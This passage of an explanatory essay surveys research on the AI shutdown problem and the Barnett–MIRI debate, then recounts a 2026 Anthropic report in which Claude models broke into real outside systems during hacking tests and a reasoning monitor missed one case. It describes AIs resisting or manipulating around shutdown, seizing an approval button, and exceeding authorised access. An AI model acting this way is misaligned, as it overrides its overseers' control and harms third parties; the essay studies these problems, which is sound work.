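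If the robot plans to pour carefully, the chance of a press is 0.1. Pouring fast then scores 0.9 and pouring carefully 0.82, so the robot switches to pouring fast. That raises the chance of a press to 0.5, where pouring fast scores 0.5 and pouring carefully 0.9, so it switches back. Choosing at random does not help. If the robot pours fast one time in six, the chance of a press is also one in six, and the two plans tie at 0.83. But the random mixture scores only 0.77, because half of all presses come while the robot is pouring fast and can't suspend itself.

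Olah and Taylor's full proposal uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do*-operator. The robot calculates what would happen if something outside the situation set the button to ON, and ignores whatever would normally lead to a press. With the 0.9 and 0.1 weights from before, taking the wire now scores about 0.82 and keeping the button 0.91, so the robot keeps the button. It also gains nothing by building an arm that presses the button on tails. Yudkowsky said this version does have solutions, but they are odd. According to Arbital, the robot would probably misjudge the world it is in, because it ignores what a press tells it about other events.

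### What later proposals give up

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this version causal indifference. They confirm that it gives an agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building other agents that would ignore the button. But it gives the agent no reason to keep people informed. In their example, under either kind of indifference, an AI manipulates its user into not asking for shutdown if that earns it even a small reward.

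Carey and Everitt's own method limits the agent to plans that meet three conditions: the agent shuts down when told to, the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and shutting down does no harm. Without the last condition, the agent could stay on by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt admit that two of the conditions depend on what the person values. If programmers could specify those values, they could build an agent to pursue them directly and would have much less need for a suspend button.

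Koen Holtman claims to have worked out the details of Armstrong's approach, with proofs. He blames the failure in 2015 on using conditional probabilities where the problem called for causal ones. His agents judge actions by their consequences in a model that deliberately differs from the world they believe they are in, so they no longer plan by their best beliefs. His proofs cover mathematical models, and developers would still have to make a real system plan this way.

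Some learning algorithms are unaffected by interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed this for Q-learning, which rates each situation by the best action available in it, so an interruption does not lower the rating. But according to Arbital, this works only because the algorithm can't represent an interruption, and more capable agents will probably be able to.

An agent might also obey because it is unsure what people want. Using a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an agent can have a reason to follow an order to stop, because the order is evidence about their values. Carey replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that this reason can disappear if the programmers make a mistake. In his game, the AI has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, and half of those cases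 end in a loss of 50. The person therefore loses an average of 2.5 from such errors, in a game where no outcome is worth more than 2.

The faulty AI ignores the order to stop. Carey then forces it to obey and compensates it for shutting down, but it can still take a detour around the place where it would receive the order. If the detour would leave it slightly worse off, it accepts shutdown. If it can gain slightly by reusing the button's hardware, it takes the detour, much as the robot took the wire. Relying on the agent's uncertainty therefore gives up the button's intended protection against programmers' errors.

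*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the most general account of the difficulty, proving three theorems about agents that need not maximise expected utility. The first shows that, under six conditions, an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly.

His second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it ranks short futures by how many it discovers, from 0 to 5, and ranks long futures the same way. That makes 36 pairs of a short and a long future. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so in at least 30 it prefers either to shut down early or to shut down late. The third theorem shows that an agent with any patience will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal now to control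 the button later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

Thornley proposes dropping completeness, a condition he thinks an agent can violate without exposing itself to sure losses. The agent would rank two futures if it shut down at the same time in both, but would have no preference between shutting down earlier and later. In one of his examples, an agent that leaves the button alone has a 0.9 probability of shutting down early, with a payoff of 1, and otherwise shuts down late, with a payoff of 3. Its average payoff is 1.2. Blocking the button lowers the payoff by 1 in either case but makes a late shutdown 90% likely, which raises the average to 1.8. An agent that maximised the average would block the button. An agent that only compared payoffs for the same shutdown time would leave it alone, because doing so gives 1 rather than 0 for an early shutdown and 3 rather than 2 for a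 late one.

To train such an agent, he would reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length. The agent would then lack the complete ranking that a utility function requires. It also seems to refrain from tampering only when tampering would put it at some disadvantage, and taking the wire was a case where tampering was advantageous.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the goal of being turned off. An AI capable enough to take control of its own off switch would use it. This gives up the requirement that the agent not cause the button to be pressed, and brings back the problem of a robot that alarms its programmers until they shut it down.

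Aran Nayebi would rank an agent's objectives so that deferring to people and keeping the off switch available come before the task. Benavoli and colleagues also treat shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task, and they argue for utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for losing another. Like Asimov's laws, such rankings have no rate at which one goal can be traded for another, and almost anything an agent does might slightly change the chance that its switch works. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

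This work may assume too pessimistic a picture of agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on need not serve them all. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly want to finish its task and still want to stop on request, or it might dislike tampering with the button. Thornley had considered training in such a dislike, but he doubts that anyone could tell whether it was general and strong enough to rely on. Thorstad also complains that the proposed solutions impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and he wants better evidence of the danger before developers accept that loss. Current models usually stop when told to, although Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found that none of the seven they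 tested did so in every scenario.

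## How was the talk reused, and do today's AI systems bear it out?

On 14 October 2016, five months after the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky outlined the same difficulties at a New York University conference on the ethics of AI. His notes, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), cover the shutdown button, the AI that made people smile, edge instantiation and the comparison with computer security.

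He also listed two ideas that matter to the later dispute. One is coherent extrapolated volition, which proposes that an AI should do what most people would agree they wanted if they knew what the AI knew and thought as fast as it did. Yudkowsky recommended this as a goal for the second AI ever built, once people were very confident that they could align it. The other is the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler described. If you estimate the value of many options and take the one with the highest estimate, you have probably picked one that you overestimated.

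### What Soares kept and changed

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave a talk at Google that he said was inspired by Yudkowsky's. The Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI, reposted the transcript on 18 April 2017. It also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where an early reader called it probably the best introduction to AI safety they had seen.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) kept the broom, the two faults in its goal, the suspend button, and the comparisons with rockets, space probes and security, but dropped the money pumps. In Soares's version, Mickey writes a scoring function and a program that looks for high-scoring actions. This avoids the question of whether an advanced agent must have a utility function, but it also leaves out Yudkowsky's reason for expecting one.

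Soares shortened the mathematics of the button and added two practical examples. A robot told to suspend itself might first start another agent to fill the cauldron, technically satisfying both goals. A robot indifferent to its button would approve a software update that deleted the button's code, because it acts as if that code will never run.

Soares's biggest change was to replace the fable about smiles with an argument from evolution. Natural selection favoured brains that spread genes, yet people want love, justice and good food for their own sake, and they use birth control. Soares expected something similar if developers train an AI by rewarding good results without understanding what happens inside it. The AI may acquire a goal that matches theirs during training but diverges once it has more options. Developers could therefore reward the right behaviour and still get the wrong goal,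 whereas the programmers in Yudkowsky's fable write down the wrong goal themselves. For this reason, Soares thought it most important to be able to look inside the system and check.

Soares also gave a real example of a solution that nobody foresaw. Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate. The winning circuit used tracks on the motherboard as a radio, picked up a signal from the test equipment, and played it back. It did not use the capacitor they had supplied. The algorithm was not at all intelligent, which suggests that unforeseen solutions do not require advanced AI.

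Some later introductions reused less of the talk. *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?*, a question-and-answer page for newcomers, takes its three reasons from Yudkowsky's comparisons with rockets, space probes and cryptography, and omits the broom story. It explains what kind of engineering problem he thought alignment was, but not why he expected an AI to resist correction. The broom story is poor evidence of the talk's influence, since Wiener and Russell had used it earlier and a later writer could have taken it from either of them.

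### What Barnett thought GPT-4 had changed

In 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. That October, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they once did. He cites the Stanford talk and takes the fable about smiles as evidence of what Yudkowsky had thought was difficult.

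Barnett granted that MIRI had never expected an advanced AI to be unable to understand human values. His claim was about value identification, the problem of specifying a function that reliably distinguishes outcomes people want from outcomes they don't. Such a function gives an answer whenever you ask, whereas an AI that merely understands the difference could lie about it or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function, with judgement close to an average person's, and that developers would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad. He accepted that this would not make an AI care about the answer.

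He was right that MIRI had treated both parts as difficult. At Google, Soares said the critical work was mostly designing a good process for learning values and connecting it properly to the part of the system that chooses actions. Barnett also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. If you expect that ability to arrive just before superhuman AI, you will not plan to use it to make superhuman AI safe.

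But MIRI had not claimed that AI could not learn values. The Stanford talk included learning from people among its research topics. Soares compared values with cats, saying that nobody can write down by hand what a cat looks like, but a system can learn to recognise one. Barnett similarly concludes that human values are too complex to write the function by hand, but that this complexity is little guide to how hard alignment is once AI can learn.

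He also did not expect near-future AIs to "fail dramatically" at filling a cauldron or at anything functionally similar. A year later, he stood by the post's content but thought he had worded it carelessly. Restating its main idea without MIRI's terms, he said that people around 2015 had imagined an AI that pursued a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models did not behave like that.

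### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Soares had answered one version of this argument in a 2017 footnote. People often told him that a clever enough AI would understand a vague instruction in English. He replied, much as Yudkowsky had in the talk, that understanding what people mean does not change what a system pursues.

He added that a false belief tends to get corrected, while a wrong goal does not. If a robot wrongly believes that a bucket has no hole, it spills water and scores badly, so it has a reason to correct the belief. But if its goal is wrong, it scores well by pursuing that goal, so its own scoring gives it no reason to change.

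In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the same information into its preferences. Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of thinking otherwise and had said so several times.

They were partly arguing about an older essay by Yudkowsky. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device that makes any specified outcome happen. Your mother is in a burning building, and since the device doesn't understand English, you ask it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as a prediction that AI would not understand human values. He said the device was not an AI, and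 that the essay was about how much information an AI's preferences would have to contain.

In a comment that year, Yudkowsky also supposed that 13,333 yes-or-no answers might be enough to specify what people want, though he said any number between a hundred and a billion would leave the problem about the same. The essay's claim was only that somebody had to get the answers into an AI's preferences as well as its beliefs, not that entering them would be hard.

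If an AI's preferences came about by pure luck, it would hardly matter whether developers needed a hundred right answers or 13,333, because even a hundred would all come out right only about once in 10³⁰ tries. Complexity matters when developers have some control over what an AI ends up wanting, but not enough to settle every detail.

Barnett discussed the note in October 2024, under the essay itself. He argued that if a function could reliably rate any state of the world, the AI would need to care only about that function, and that pointing to one function is much simpler than spelling out everything people value. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew how to make an AI care about any chosen thing, simple or not. He added that the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it were a person pressing a button to approve of outcomes, the AI might discover that drugging the person or seizing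 the button worked just as well.

Barnett replied that judging work is usually easier than producing it, and that people could use other AI tools to help them judge and to keep the AI from tampering. He was more optimistic that the supervisor would stay in control. By then the disagreement had moved from the content of human values to how to secure whatever measures them, which is close to the talk's suspend-button problem.

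Even a judge that nobody can tamper with may fail if an AI searches hard for plans the judge will approve, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one plan in 10,000 is disastrous but gets top marks from the judge, and that these mistakes are independent. That is an excellent record for checking a single plan. But an AI that searches through 10,000 plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one such mistake, and it will have no reason to prefer a good plan with the same marks.

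Barnett first defined value identification as specifying a function that can be "optimized safely", but in a footnote he required only that the function's judgements match those of ordinary people fairly well. GPT-4 was good evidence that AI could meet the second standard, but much weaker evidence about the first, because people were asking it about ordinary outcomes and seldom using its answers to drive a powerful search. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. He may be right about a system that acts much as a person would, but the robot with the cauldron was not meant as an example of one.

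Some commenters on his post disagreed about which part of the problem was unsolved. Vojta Kovarik thought that language models already cared about people's preferences, and that the unsolved problem was making powerful AI keep caring in new situations and under much more pressure to get results. He said he would be more hopeful if developers could, without adding filters, make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules.

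Another commenter called the rise of deep learning very bad news for alignment, because nobody can easily see how such systems work, and called language models a small piece of good news. The commenter thought the values to aim for were low impact and a willingness to accept correction, which people don't have and so don't display in the text that models learn from. Someone else replied that people write about both, so a model can learn the ideas. That seems right, but it again concerns only what the model knows.

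### How current models follow instructions

People can ask a current language model to fill a cauldron without writing it a utility function. The model would draw on what it has learned about buckets, floors and people, and would usually stop once the cauldron was full. The first fault the talk describes, a goal that leaves out nearly everything else, has become much less common in ordinary work, as Barnett said it would. In tests of office work, however, models still made unauthorised changes when a request left something unclear, and occasionally when it didn't.

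The most serious evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing the assigned task.

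The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the test with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake seems to have come from a gap in the instructions.

Claude Mythos 5 is the harder case for Barnett. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. That is closer to Soares's footnote, in which a system has the relevant knowledge but that knowledge has too little effect on what it does. The comparison isn't exact, because it is uncertain what the model believed. Anthropic at first accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated, and later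 regretted relying on them.

Neither model behaved quite like the broom. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and the models sometimes tried to stop the task. The AI in the fable, by contrast, hid its plans so it could keep producing smiles.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But the search doesn't give a failure rate, because its first stage flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts for possible signs of internet access, which a model needs to break into outside systems. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the situation was simulated.

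The incidents also bear on a hope one of Barnett's supporters raised in 2023, that if a model has to think in written language, people can read its thoughts and catch a bad plan. Anthropic tested a monitor of this kind on the records of the incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real, but it caught the others. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

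How well Barnett's prediction has held up depends on which tasks count as similar to filling a cauldron. It has held up well for everyday requests. But some models failed dramatically in the hacking tests, which, like Yudkowsky's example, set a narrow task and left out the limits. No programmer had written the wrong utility function in those tests, however. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training, but found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

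### Yudkowsky's later emphasis

This is closer to the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares stress in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They worry less there about a programmer writing down the wrong goal than about training that produces an AI whose goals nobody chose. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on the Computational Complexity blog, they believe that we can reason about an advanced AI as though it had desires, and that these will conflict with human needs. The first of these views is similar to the talk's claim that advanced agents will behave as if they had consistent utilities.

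The comparison with evolution that Soares used at Google has become one of the main points of dispute. Harms, commenting on an exchange about the book between the philosopher Will MacAskill and Bensinger, agrees with MacAskill that the comparison is informative but of limited value. The basic difference is that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce particular goals. They can also test a model, find a fault and train it again. Evolution does show that selecting for one result can produce a mind that wants others, but we can't infer from it how often this will happen when somebody is watching for it.

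The change of emphasis protects the argument from much of Barnett's criticism, because a model can describe human values perfectly without having acquired them in training. It also makes the argument harder to test by questioning a model. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues criticized the book for offering very little empirical evidence. A reader defending it replied that an argument about a future danger can be sound before anyone observes the danger. That is true, but the book's premises about training concern systems people can already study.

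A participant in the 2024 discussion had asked Yudkowsky what evidence would count against his view. One suggestion was a model that matched top humans at long computer tasks, let people switch it off or alter it, and generally carried out instructions as intended, with no blatant disobedience. The other was AI helping people make strawberries identical to real ones down to the cell, and sell them in shops, without a catastrophe. The Claude models in the incidents worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a time, so the first test is no longer far off. Their conduct would make it hard to say that test had been passed, but recklessly pursuing an exercise is also far from the takeover Yudkowsky predicts.

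His practical advice has changed more than his argument. He ended the Stanford talk by suggesting where newcomers could start work on the technical problems. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, reports that he and Soares now want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model.
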